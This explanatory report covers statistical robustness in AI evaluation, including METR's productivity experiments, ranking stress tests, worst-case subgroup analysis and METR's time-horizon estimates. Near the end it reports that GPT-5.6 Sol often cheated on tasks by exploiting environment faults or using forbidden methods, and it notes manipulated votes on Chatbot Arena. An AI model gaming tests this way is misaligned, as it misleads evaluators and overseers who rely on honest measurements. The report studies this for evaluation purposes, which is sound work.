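People can also remove themselves from the data. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more (METR, 2026). Neither result clearly shows a speedup, and METR considers both unreliable because the people and tasks that would gain most from AI were the most likely to be missing.

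Some developers refused to join the study because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

These gaps arose before METR assigned the tasks, so the comparison can still be fair for the tasks in the study, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the developers' work. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on tasks that developers submit and 50% on tasks that they withhold. If the withheld tasks would make up 30% of their working time without AI, the true saving is 22%, but even a perfect experiment on the submitted tasks would find 10%.

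A third gap arose after the assignment and can bias the comparison between work with and without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the speedup. This is a judgement about the direction of the bias, so it is weaker than the bounds on a SWE-bench score, which hold whatever the missing results are. Other errors could make the estimates too high. For instance, developers found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

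METR is considering several new designs. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, though they might be less like the developers' normal work. Assigning each person to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce bias from which tasks people submit, but METR expects even more people to refuse, and the estimates would be less precise. METR also plans to use surveys and records of real AI use, which don't require anyone to give up AI.

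### Comparing the remedies

Full reporting is the best remedy when someone already has the missing results. If a developer publishes all 27 variants' scores, readers can compare the best score with the average. Developers who don't want to reveal unreleased models can instead test the chosen variant again on new items, which removes the luck from its score. Neither step helps when the results never existed, as with the tasks that developers withheld from METR's study.

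Pre-registration means that evaluators record their plan before they see any results. The plan can fix the benchmarks, the number of attempts and the rules for excluding runs. Using the same 477 tasks for every model in its o3 announcement similarly keeps OpenAI from dropping a task because one model failed it. Pre-registration prevents selective reporting only if someone checks the published results against the plan. It can't stop participants from dropping out, and having to specify tasks in advance didn't stop the developers in METR's study from choosing which ones to submit.

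Imputation replaces each missing result with a prediction. If similar models solved 60% of OpenAI's 23 missing tasks, an evaluator could add about 14 successes to the assumed 334 and estimate a full score of 69.6%. Treating these predictions as real results would make the standard error too small. Statisticians therefore usually fill the gaps many times with different plausible values and include the variation in the final uncertainty. This works if the results are missing at random. If a developer hid a score because it was unexpectedly poor, a prediction based on the model's other scores will be too high.

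Evaluators can also model why the results are missing. Suppose a developer publishes 90% of the scores that beat an index's predictions and 30% of those that fall short. Readers see 18 scores above the predictions and six below. Dividing by the publication rates gives an estimated 20 of each, so the model beats the predictions half the time, rather than the three-quarters seen in the published scores. If the developer instead publishes 60% of the scores that fall short, the estimate is 20 above and ten below. Evaluators can't tell from the published scores which rate is right, but they could find out from independent tests on the omitted benchmarks.

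*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) applies this approach to METR's missing developers and tasks. It arrives at a speedup of about 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole. The paper deliberately uses assumptions that favour a large speedup and doesn't present the result as a best guess. The increase from 6% to 20% depends on how much AI would have helped with the missing work, which nobody measured.

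## How are stress tests with deliberately biased data designed?

A stress test repeats an analysis on data that the evaluator has biased on purpose, to find how large a defect in the data would have to be to overturn the conclusion. This helps because evaluators often can't measure the actual defect, such as the effect of the work that developers withheld from METR. If the conclusion changes only when the added bias is far larger than any plausible defect, it is robust to that defect.

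### The common procedure

Stress tests of very different data follow the same five steps:

1. State the conclusion precisely enough that everyone can tell when it has changed.
2. Choose a plausible defect, such as wrong answer keys, hidden failures, or noise in the estimates of how long tasks take people.
3. Apply the defect in rising doses, for example to 1%, 2% and 5% of the items.
4. Repeat the whole analysis at each dose, including any filtering or model fitting. If chance decides which items the defect hits, repeat each dose many times.
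5. Report the dose at which the conclusion changes, next to the best estimate of the defect's real size.

In the earlier example, models A and B got 80% and 84% of 198 items right. B alone solved 19 items and A alone solved 11, so B leads by eight items. A stress test can check whether the conclusion "B scores higher than A" would hold if some items don't belong in the test. If the evaluator removes items that only B solved, A takes the lead after nine removals, or 4.5% of the test. If the evaluator removes half the items at random, B stays ahead in about 90% of repeats.

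Random removal shows what happens if the defect is unrelated to the results, as when a server crashes. Worst-case removal finds the smallest defect that could overturn the conclusion. Evaluators can also test the many real defects that fall between these extremes. For example, if about three in four of the removed items had favoured B, 17 removals would put A ahead.

Altering a result can change the gap between A and B by twice as much as removing it. If a wrong answer key gave B a point that A deserved, correcting the key lowers B's score by one item and raises A's by one. Five such errors, in 2.5% of the items, would be enough to reverse this ranking.

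### The Bradley-Terry model

In a plain average, it is obvious which items to remove to hurt a model most. It is less obvious in ratings based on votes, because one vote can affect many models' ratings. Arena and similar sites calculate their ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each AI model $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and assumes that

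$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

A score lead of 0.1 means a 52.5% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 means 95%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Because only differences between scores matter, the evaluator fixes one model's score. To include ties, Chatbot Arena counted every win or loss twice and every tie as one win and one loss.

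### Removing the most influential votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the few votes that hold a ranking in place. Trying every combination is impractical, since 57,477 votes contain about 1.65 billion pairs and far more larger sets. Their method, which adapts one that Broderick, Giordano and Meager published in 2020, estimates each vote's effect instead:

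1. Fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and note which models are in the top $k$.
2. Pair each model in the top $k$ with each model outside it, and start with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Calculate an influence score for every vote, which estimates how much the gap between the two models would change without that vote.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the higher model ahead, up to a chosen share of the data, such as 1%.
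5. Fit the model again to the remaining votes. If the two models have swapped places, the ranking is not robust at that dose. Otherwise, move on to the next pair.

For step 3, let $y_n$ be 1 if the first model in vote $n$ won and 0 if it lost, and let $p_n$ be its fitted chance of winning. Let $x_n$ be a list with 1 for the first model, −1 for the second and 0 for all the others. Leaving ties aside, removing the vote changes the scores by approximately

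$$-H^{-1}x_n\,(y_n-p_n), \qquad H=\sum_n p_n(1-p_n)\,x_n x_n^{\top}.$$

The term $y_n-p_n$ measures how surprising the vote was. If a leading model has a 95% chance of beating a weak one, a loss counts 19 times as much as a win (0.95 against 0.05). The matrix $H$ measures how much information the votes contain about each model, so a single vote matters less when a model has many other votes.

The influence scores are approximate, but the refit in step 5 is exact, so any reported reversal is real. The check took less than three minutes on a personal computer for about 50,000 votes.

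The table shows how many votes or games Huang and colleagues had to remove to change the leader. They also removed 1% of the data at random, repeating this 100 times, and the last column shows how often the leader stayed the same.

| Data | Judges | Removed to change the leader | Share of the data | Same leader after random removal of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% | 77% |
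| NBA basketball | None (game results) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% | 100% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% | 100% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% | 100% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% | 100% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% | 100% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% | 100% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% | 100% |

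Two preview versions of GPT-4, from 2023 and early 2024, led the main Chatbot Arena data. The paper is inconsistent about which one was first, but both removed votes were losses by the later version, GPT-4-0125-preview, so removing them can only have helped that model. It had lost to two models ranked far below it, Vicuna-13b on a question about packaging Python code and StripedHyena-Nous-7B on ideas for C++ projects.

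GPT-5.1 judged both losing answers clearly better, and Huang and colleagues suggest the two votes may be outliers. But the Bradley-Terry model doesn't use the text of the answers, so any other loss to the same opponent would have had the same influence.

### What a worst-case removal proves

A worst-case removal proves that a ranking depends on a few votes, but not that those votes were wrong or that the new ranking is better. In the basketball data, for example, removing 17 games changes which team ranks first, even though nobody misjudged who won them.

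This sensitivity arises mainly because the leaders are nearly tied. Suppose a model has 3,000 votes, mostly against fairly close opponents. Removing one surprising loss raises its Arena rating by only about 0.3 points, so removing two votes can change the leader only if the top two are within about half a point. Huang and colleagues had to remove 38 votes to change the leader when they left out the second-placed model, and 63 when they left out the second to fifth. Sixty-three votes is still only 0.1% of the total, so the near-tie between the top two explains much of the sensitivity but not all of it.

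Measuring removed votes as a percentage of all votes also exaggerates the contrast between arenas. Every removed vote involved at least one of the models that swapped places, but most Chatbot Arena votes involved neither of the two leaders. MT-bench has only six models, so if votes were spread evenly, about 60% of them would involve at least one of any two given models, compared with about 9% in an arena of 45 models. The difference in the number of models could explain a factor of about seven, but the shares in the table differ by a factor of almost 800.

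Huang and colleagues think MT-bench is more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. That may be part of the reason, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-4 may have led Claude-v1 by a wide margin, and the two can't be told apart with this data. Human votes were more robust than AI judges' verdicts on MT-bench but mostly less robust on Chatbot Arena.

Confidence intervals don't measure this kind of sensitivity. Suppose one model beats another in 51,000 of 100,000 votes. Its lead is more than six standard errors from zero, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. But removing 2,001 of its wins, just over 2% of the votes, would put the other model ahead. With a million votes and the same win rate, the lead would be 20 standard errors from zero, and removing the same share of votes would still reverse it. Collecting more votes reduces chance error, but it doesn't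 protect a narrow lead against a defect that affects a fixed share of the votes.

Arena also publishes rankings in which a model places below another only if their confidence intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes (0.05%) from the Chatbot Arena data changed which models shared first place. This is a smaller change than producing a new outright winner, because adding just one model to the group counts as a change.

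The method can miss a set of votes whose removal would change the ranking, because each vote may look unimportant when the others make up for its absence. Statisticians call this masking. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a ranking may not be robust even when their method finds no reversal. For the same reason, 92 is only an upper limit on the number of votes that must be removed to change MT-bench's leader. Recalculating the influence scores after removing each vote might find a smaller set, but the researchers didn't try this.

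They recommend running the check before publishing a ranking. They also suggest asking voters how confident they are and using prompts that separate models better. These changes could reduce noise, but if two models are equally good, more careful testing won't produce a robust order, and reporting a tie would be more accurate.

### Added and altered votes

Other stress tests add or change votes instead of removing them. Huang and colleagues describe two such studies. One of them, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), found that adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones could significantly change the top rankings. These votes could change a model's rank even if none of them involved that model. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found no case in which removing a few votes between other models changed a model's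 rank.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) simulated careless voters by replacing 10% of votes with random choices. This moved two models by up to five ranks. The study followed only three models, so it doesn't show how common such large moves are.

A few hundred dishonest votes out of 1.7 million is about 0.02%, one five-hundredth of the 10% that are random. Dishonest votes are more powerful because they all push in the same direction. A random vote agrees with the honest one half the time, so making 10% of votes random changes only about 5% of the results, and many of those changes cancel out.

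If careless voters are spread evenly across all pairs of models, they pull every win rate towards 50%. A model that wins 60% of its votes against another would win 59%, so the gap shrinks, but the order should stay the same apart from chance. If careless votes affect only one model, its rating falls relative to the rest. A drop from 60% to 59% lowers its rating by about seven points on Arena's scale, which is enough to move it down several places where ratings are close together.

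Whether a test adds a realistic amount of biased data depends on how well a site screens its votes. Other researchers have proposed logins, limits on how often one person can vote, and software that detects suspicious patterns. These measures can make it harder to add hundreds of dishonest votes, but they are less likely to stop an honest visitor from voting carelessly.

### Simulated missing data

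Nobody knows the correct ranking for real votes, so tests that use them show only whether the ranking changes. With simulated data, researchers can check whether a method gets the right answer. In their May 2026 study of item response models, Qu and colleagues chose the true abilities of simulated models and the true difficulties of simulated items. They then generated right and wrong answers, deleted some, and checked how well their method recovered the original values. By default, each dataset had 1,000 models and 1,000 items, and they used 50 datasets for each setting.

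They deleted answers in three ways:

- For data missing completely at random, every answer had the same chance of deletion. The researchers raised the share of missing answers from 0 to 80%.
- For data missing at random, the chance of deletion depended on positions in the table of results. With $s_{ij}$ for the average position of model $i$ and item $j$, scaled from 0 to 1, the chance was

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(c+2s_{ij})}},$$

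where the researchers set $c$ to get the overall share of missing answers they wanted. The odds of deletion were about seven times as high at the end of the table as at the start.
- For data missing not at random, the researchers chose some items by chance and deleted every wrong answer to them. They left all answers to the other items in place.

In the first two cases, estimates were less accurate when more answers were missing, but about as good as those from the best competing methods. In the third case, Qu and colleagues report that their method still ranked the models and items well and estimated the underlying scores accurately. A standard software package, mirt, repeatedly failed to produce any estimate.

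The last two tests are easier than they sound. In the second, the researchers drew abilities and difficulties without regard to position in the table, so the gaps, though uneven, didn't fall more often on weak models or hard items. A harder test would sort the models by size or the items by subject, so that the gaps coincide with real differences.

In the third test, only right answers remain on the items with deletions, so those items give no information about which models are better or how hard the items were. The untouched items still give the correct ranking. The deletion rule is also the same for all models. Suppose instead that model A has complete results and scores 80%, while model B's true score is 75% but half of its failures are missing. B then appears to score 86% and overtakes A. Good recovery in the simulation isn't evidence that the method would handle this kind of selective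 reporting.

The simulation also doesn't settle how to treat refusals. Qu and colleagues list safety refusals among the causes of completely random gaps, although models are most likely to refuse dangerous items. Their third test is meant to include items that trigger safety measures, but it deletes only wrong answers. A model can also refuse an item it could have answered correctly, which is more worrying in a test of dangerous capabilities.

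Evaluators can run similar tests on their own data. If they have complete results for 20 models, they can delete some of the results according to a suspected pattern and compare the new ranking with the original. The complete results serve as the reference, though any errors already in them remain.

### The worst-off subgroup

A stress test can also change the mix of cases. If real use contains more of the cases a model handles badly, the model's average performance will be lower than in the test. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) calculates how much lower it could be, and the evaluator doesn't have to name the vulnerable groups in advance.

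The evaluator first chooses some recorded attributes $Z$, such as language, length of request or the user's age. Let $\mu(Z)$ be the average loss for cases with those attributes. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, $\mu(Z)$ is a failure rate. The worst-case loss $W_\alpha$ is the highest average loss of any subgroup that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of all cases. This equals the average over the worst share $\alpha$:

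$$W_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(Z)\mid \mu(Z)\ge q_{1-\alpha}\right],$$

where $q_{1-\alpha}$ is the cutoff that separates the worst share $\alpha$ from the rest. The formula assumes that no group of cases sits exactly on the cutoff.

To turn this into a certificate, the evaluator sets the highest acceptable loss $\bar\ell$ and finds the smallest share at which the worst case is still acceptable:

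$$\alpha^* = \inf\{\alpha : W_\alpha \le \bar\ell\}.$$

Every subgroup larger than $\alpha^*$ then has an acceptable average loss. A small $\alpha^*$ is good because only small subgroups can have an average loss above the limit.

Suppose a test has ten items, each representing an equally common kind of request, and the evaluator knows from many runs how often the model fails on each.

| Language | Failure rates on the five items |
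|---|---|
| English | 0%, 0%, 5%, 5%, 10% |
| French | 5%, 5%, 20%, 30%, 60% |

The average failure rate is 14%. The worst item has a rate of 60%, the worst two average 45%, and the worst three average 36.7%. The worst four average

$$W_{0.4} = \frac{60+30+20+10}{4} = 30\%.$$

If the highest acceptable failure rate is 30%, then $\alpha^*$ is 40%. Any group of users that makes at least 40% of all requests will see a failure rate of 30% or less, but a group that makes fewer may see a higher one.

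This is a form of reweighting in which the evaluator picks the least favourable weights. Here each of the four worst items gets a weight of 2.5 and the others get zero. In general, the weights can make any kind of case at most $1/\alpha$ times as common as it was in the test. If an evaluator is confident that no kind of request is more than 2.5 times as common in real use as in the test, the overall failure rate in use should be at most 30%. This assumes that each kind of request is equally hard in both settings.

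Most tests run each item only a few times, so the evaluator doesn't know $\mu(Z)$. Treating each result as its own group would be useless, because for any model that fails 14% of its runs, the worst 14% of runs are all failures. Li and colleagues instead use part of the data to train a separate model that predicts the loss from the attributes. They apply it to the rest of the data to find the share of cases with the highest predicted loss, then correct the predictions by the average difference between actual and predicted loss in that group. The result is roughly the group's actual loss, measured on cases that weren't used to train the predictor. They repeat this with different parts of the data and average the estimates.

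Using fresh cases keeps chance failures in the first part of the data from making the worst group look worse than it is. But if the predictor misses some of the worst cases, the estimate will be too low and the model will look more robust than it is. Small subgroups also give imprecise estimates. In a test of 1,000 cases, the worst 5% contains only 50, and a failure rate of 30% in that group has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

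Li and colleagues illustrate how to choose $\alpha$ with a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone, so checking each attribute separately would have missed some of the worst groups. To protect patients of every race aged 50 or older, they suggest setting $\alpha$ to the share of patients in the smallest such group, which was 5%.

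### Holding part of the population fixed

The worst-off subgroup may be unrealistic because it changes everything about the data at once. In the ten-item example, three of the four worst items are French, so the worst case assumes that 75% of requests are in French. An evaluator who knows that French requests will stay at 50% needs a different test.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the evaluator hold some attributes fixed while others change. The method looks for the worst subgroup of a given size that still has the same mix of the fixed attributes as the full data. With the language mix fixed, the worst 40% must contain two English and two French items. Its failure rate is

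$$\frac{10+5+60+30}{4} = 26.25\%,$$

compared with 30% when the language mix can change.

The researchers applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from emergency department records. Hospitals differ in how often doctors order a particular laboratory test, so the researchers let the ordering pattern change while keeping patients' demographics and the rate of sepsis fixed. Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients.

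When the worst subgroup contained 39% of patients in the original hospital's data, its ordering rate was 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subgroup was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well within the 95% confidence interval. This is better evidence than a simulation, but it comes from one pair of hospitals in the same health network. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate.

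The search also showed that the model's accuracy fell in subgroups where a test order was less closely linked to sepsis, as might happen in hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest using such findings to improve a model or write a warning label. A second model, trained to cope with changes in test ordering, did significantly better than the first when the researchers judged each on the 10% or less of patients for whom it did worst.

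Li and colleagues argue that Subbaswamy and colleagues' method for estimating the worst-case loss does not properly correct for errors in the cutoff that defines the worst group. They object to the calculation, not to the idea of holding attributes fixed. The problem may matter little in practice, because a slightly wrong cutoff barely changes the worst-case loss.

As with reweighting, neither method can cover situations missing from the data. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

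### Choosing realistic doses

A tipping point is informative only when compared with the likely size of the defect. Sometimes the size is known, as when 23 of 500 tasks would not run. For wrong answer keys, the evaluator should test error rates up to at least the top of the confidence interval from a relabelled sample, which was 4.3% in the earlier example of six errors in 300 items. For changes in the mix of cases, differences between two hospitals, or between two years of usage records, suggest how large the changes are likely to be.

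The evaluator also has to decide how the defect could be related to the results. Adding the defect at random suits accidents that affect all models alike. Adding it where it would distort the conclusion most makes more sense if someone has a reason to manipulate the data, or if a wrong conclusion would do serious harm. For most other defects, a series of tests in which the defect increasingly favours one model is more representative. Evaluators should decide how much of the defect to add before seeing the results, since they could otherwise stop just before the conclusion changes.

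When a worst-case dose of realistic size overturns a conclusion, the evaluator can inspect the data responsible. In the example of models A and B, five badly placed wrong keys would reverse the ranking. An error rate of 4.3% would mean eight or nine wrong keys among 198 items, so the ranking fails the worst-case test. But the two models score differently on only 30 items, so experts could check those 30 keys to find out whether the errors fall where they would reverse the ranking.

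A conclusion that passes one stress test can still be vulnerable to other defects. MT-bench's ranking survived the removal of 1% of its votes, but all the votes concern the same 80 questions, and different questions might favour a different model. If judges prefer long answers, that bias affects nearly every vote, and removing a few won't eliminate it. Two defects can also overturn a conclusion together when neither would alone. B's lead over A would survive either three badly placed wrong keys or the removal of any three items, but three such keys together with the removal of three other items that only B solved would put A ahead.

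## How far does METR's time-horizon estimate depend on its tasks and runs?

METR has run stress tests of this kind on its own best-known result, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures the difficulty of tasks the model can complete, not how long it can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the estimate ignores how long the model takes.

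### From task results to a horizon

The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 of them in about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR measures a task's human time by paying skilled professionals to complete it against the clock and taking the geometric mean of the successful attempts. This gives one very slow person less weight than an ordinary average does. METR reports that ordinary averages would have made the times about 25% longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

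Each model attempts every task about six to eight times, and a program marks each run as a success or a failure. METR then assumes that the model's chance of completing a task with human time $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, because $p$ equals one half when $t = h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A computer finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the recorded results most probable, giving each task less weight if it belongs to a large family. The same curve gives the 80% horizon:

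$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, $h$ is about 12 hours and $\beta$ is about 0.6. The 80% horizon is therefore about 1 hour 10 minutes.

### Few long tasks, and fewer measured ones

A 12-hour horizon estimate depends heavily on tasks of roughly that length. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take humans eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for five of those, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

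The previous version had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and the additions made the results more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks, which left few failures from which to estimate the limit of its ability. Its interval, bootstrapped over families, tasks and runs, extends from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

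Repeating runs on the same tasks adds much less information than new tasks would. Nguyen and Fithian expect that if a model's runs on a task were independent, they would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases, but in METR's data this happens in 83%. Runs after the first one or two on a task therefore mostly repeat the earlier results.

METR also changed the software that runs the tests when it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, but this mattered less than the choice of tasks. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. When both the tasks and the software changed, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

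### Changing the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The program had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A researcher at METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the estimates. Opus 4.6's estimate changed the most because its horizon was closest to the longest tasks in the suite.

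| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard analysis | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Only successes on tasks under 15 minutes | about 9 h | over 2 h |
| Public tasks removed | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 h | little change |

METR considers the choice of tasks more important than any of these changes, because a different sample of tasks often doubles or halves a horizon. The published interval already accounts for this variation, and every 50% horizon in the table falls inside it.

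The researcher also tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve. For recent models, the reasonable ones lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare them, the researcher repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions, which is a good reason to prefer 8 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours. But several other methods, including the standard one, predicted almost as well.

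METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks. Removing them to check for contamination changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but lowered that of Opus 4.6 by 40%. That drop was almost entirely due to RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0–50% of its runs and Opus 4.6 in 86–100%.

Including the RE-Bench tasks adds almost five hours to Opus 4.6's time horizon, apparently because this handful of tasks suits the model. Contamination probably isn't the main reason. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve optimizing something. The lower estimate without RE-Bench isn't necessarily more accurate, because removing those tasks also removes a kind of work that the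 horizon is meant to cover.

### Why better results can lower the estimate

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would fall from 12 hours to 9 if it had never failed a task under 15 minutes, even though its record would be strictly better. This is because the fitting method penalizes surprising failures heavily. A failure adds $-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.7$ to the total error on a task where the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, but $-\ln 0.001 \approx 6.9$, ten times as much, where it predicts a 99.9% chance.

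Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks. The fitted curve is flatter as a result, because a flatter curve gives those failures a higher probability. The same slope applies to long tasks, so the curve also falls more slowly there and crosses 50% later. Failures on tasks of 50 or 100 hours could pull the curve down again, but the suite has no tasks that long.

Slopes of about 0.6 and 0.95 reproduce METR's two results. Both curves predict that Opus 4.6 completes about two-thirds of four-hour tasks. The flatter curve predicts 91% success on 15-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks, while the steeper one predicts 97% and 24%. The extra three hours in the published horizon therefore come from mistakes on easy tasks rather than better performance on long ones. In METR's tests, only Opus 4.6 showed a large effect of this kind.

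### Correcting for noise in task lengths

The formula treats each task's human time as exact, but people's times vary widely. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of about four. Averaging four successful attempts would reduce the first factor to about 1.6, but the 26 long tasks without measured times have no times to average.

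Errors in METR's task lengths don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are more likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated. A model that completes a "16-hour" task may have done work that takes a human eight hours. Capping all task lengths at eight hours, a crude correction, lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%.

METR also tried SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, a method that John Cook and Leonard Stefanski introduced in 1994. It makes the noise worse on purpose, observes the effect, and works backwards:

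1. Estimate the noise already in the data. On a logarithmic scale, METR put its standard deviation at $0.78/\sqrt{n}$ for a task with $n$ successful human attempts and at 1.05 for an expert's estimate.
2. Multiply each task length by a random factor whose variance, on that scale, is $\lambda$ times the variance of the existing noise. At $\lambda = 1$, this adds as much noise again. METR created 200 datasets for each value of $\lambda$.
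3. Recalculate the horizon $H$ for each dataset and fit the curve $H(\lambda) = H(0)\,e^{b\lambda}$.
4. Extend the curve back to $\lambda = -1$, where the total noise would be zero:

$$H(-1) = H(0)\,e^{-b}.$$

For Opus 4.6, this lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. The drop implies that $b$ is about 0.45, so doubling the noise variance raised the horizon by about 57% on average.

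Individual datasets varied widely around that average, with the horizon changing by between 0 and +150% when as much noise was added as METR thinks already exists. If removing that noise has the reverse effect, the horizon would fall by between 0 and 60%, since $1/2.5 = 0.4$. METR roughly estimates a reduction of about 30% for the leading models but can't rule out anything in that range. SIMEX also assumes that the curve keeps its shape below $\lambda = 0$, where there are no data to check it.

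With four different curves, the corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 ranged only from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. Much of the earlier disagreement between the curves may therefore have come from how noise affects each one. When METR also removed the public tasks, the range was 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, around the bottom of the published interval.

Another weakness in the human times has the opposite effect, making the estimated horizon too short. METR leaves out people's failed attempts because many failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But if someone worked on a task for ten hours without finishing, the task may well take longer than the successful attempts suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including these attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A pseudonymous blogger did the analysis and had AI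 write nearly all the code, so it needs independent checking. Still, correcting only for noise could easily make the horizon too short.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on which runs METR counted. The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

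| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | Not given |

The upper end of the second interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several long tasks. Those tasks were especially informative because a horizon depends on the task length at which a model goes from succeeding to failing, and for a strong model this happens among the longest tasks.

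Suppose a model completes every short task and attempts ten long ones. It solves three honestly, fails two, and cheats on the other five in every run. If the evaluator counts cheating as failure, the model's success rate on long tasks is 30%, so the curve must cross 50% at a shorter length. If the evaluator drops those five tasks, the rate is 60% and the crossing moves beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which makes the horizon an extrapolation. Counting the cheating as success raises the rate to 80% and moves the crossing even further.

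None of the treatments measures how well the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure makes the horizon too short if the model could have solved some of those tasks properly. Any cheating METR missed makes the horizon too long. The two extreme treatments act like bounds on the effect of the detected cheating, and their estimates differ by a factor of more than 20.

METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based these conclusions on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That evidence is less independent than METR's own tests, because OpenAI supplied the scores and the trend describes earlier models. OpenAI also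 had to approve the report before publication, although METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

### The case against the graph

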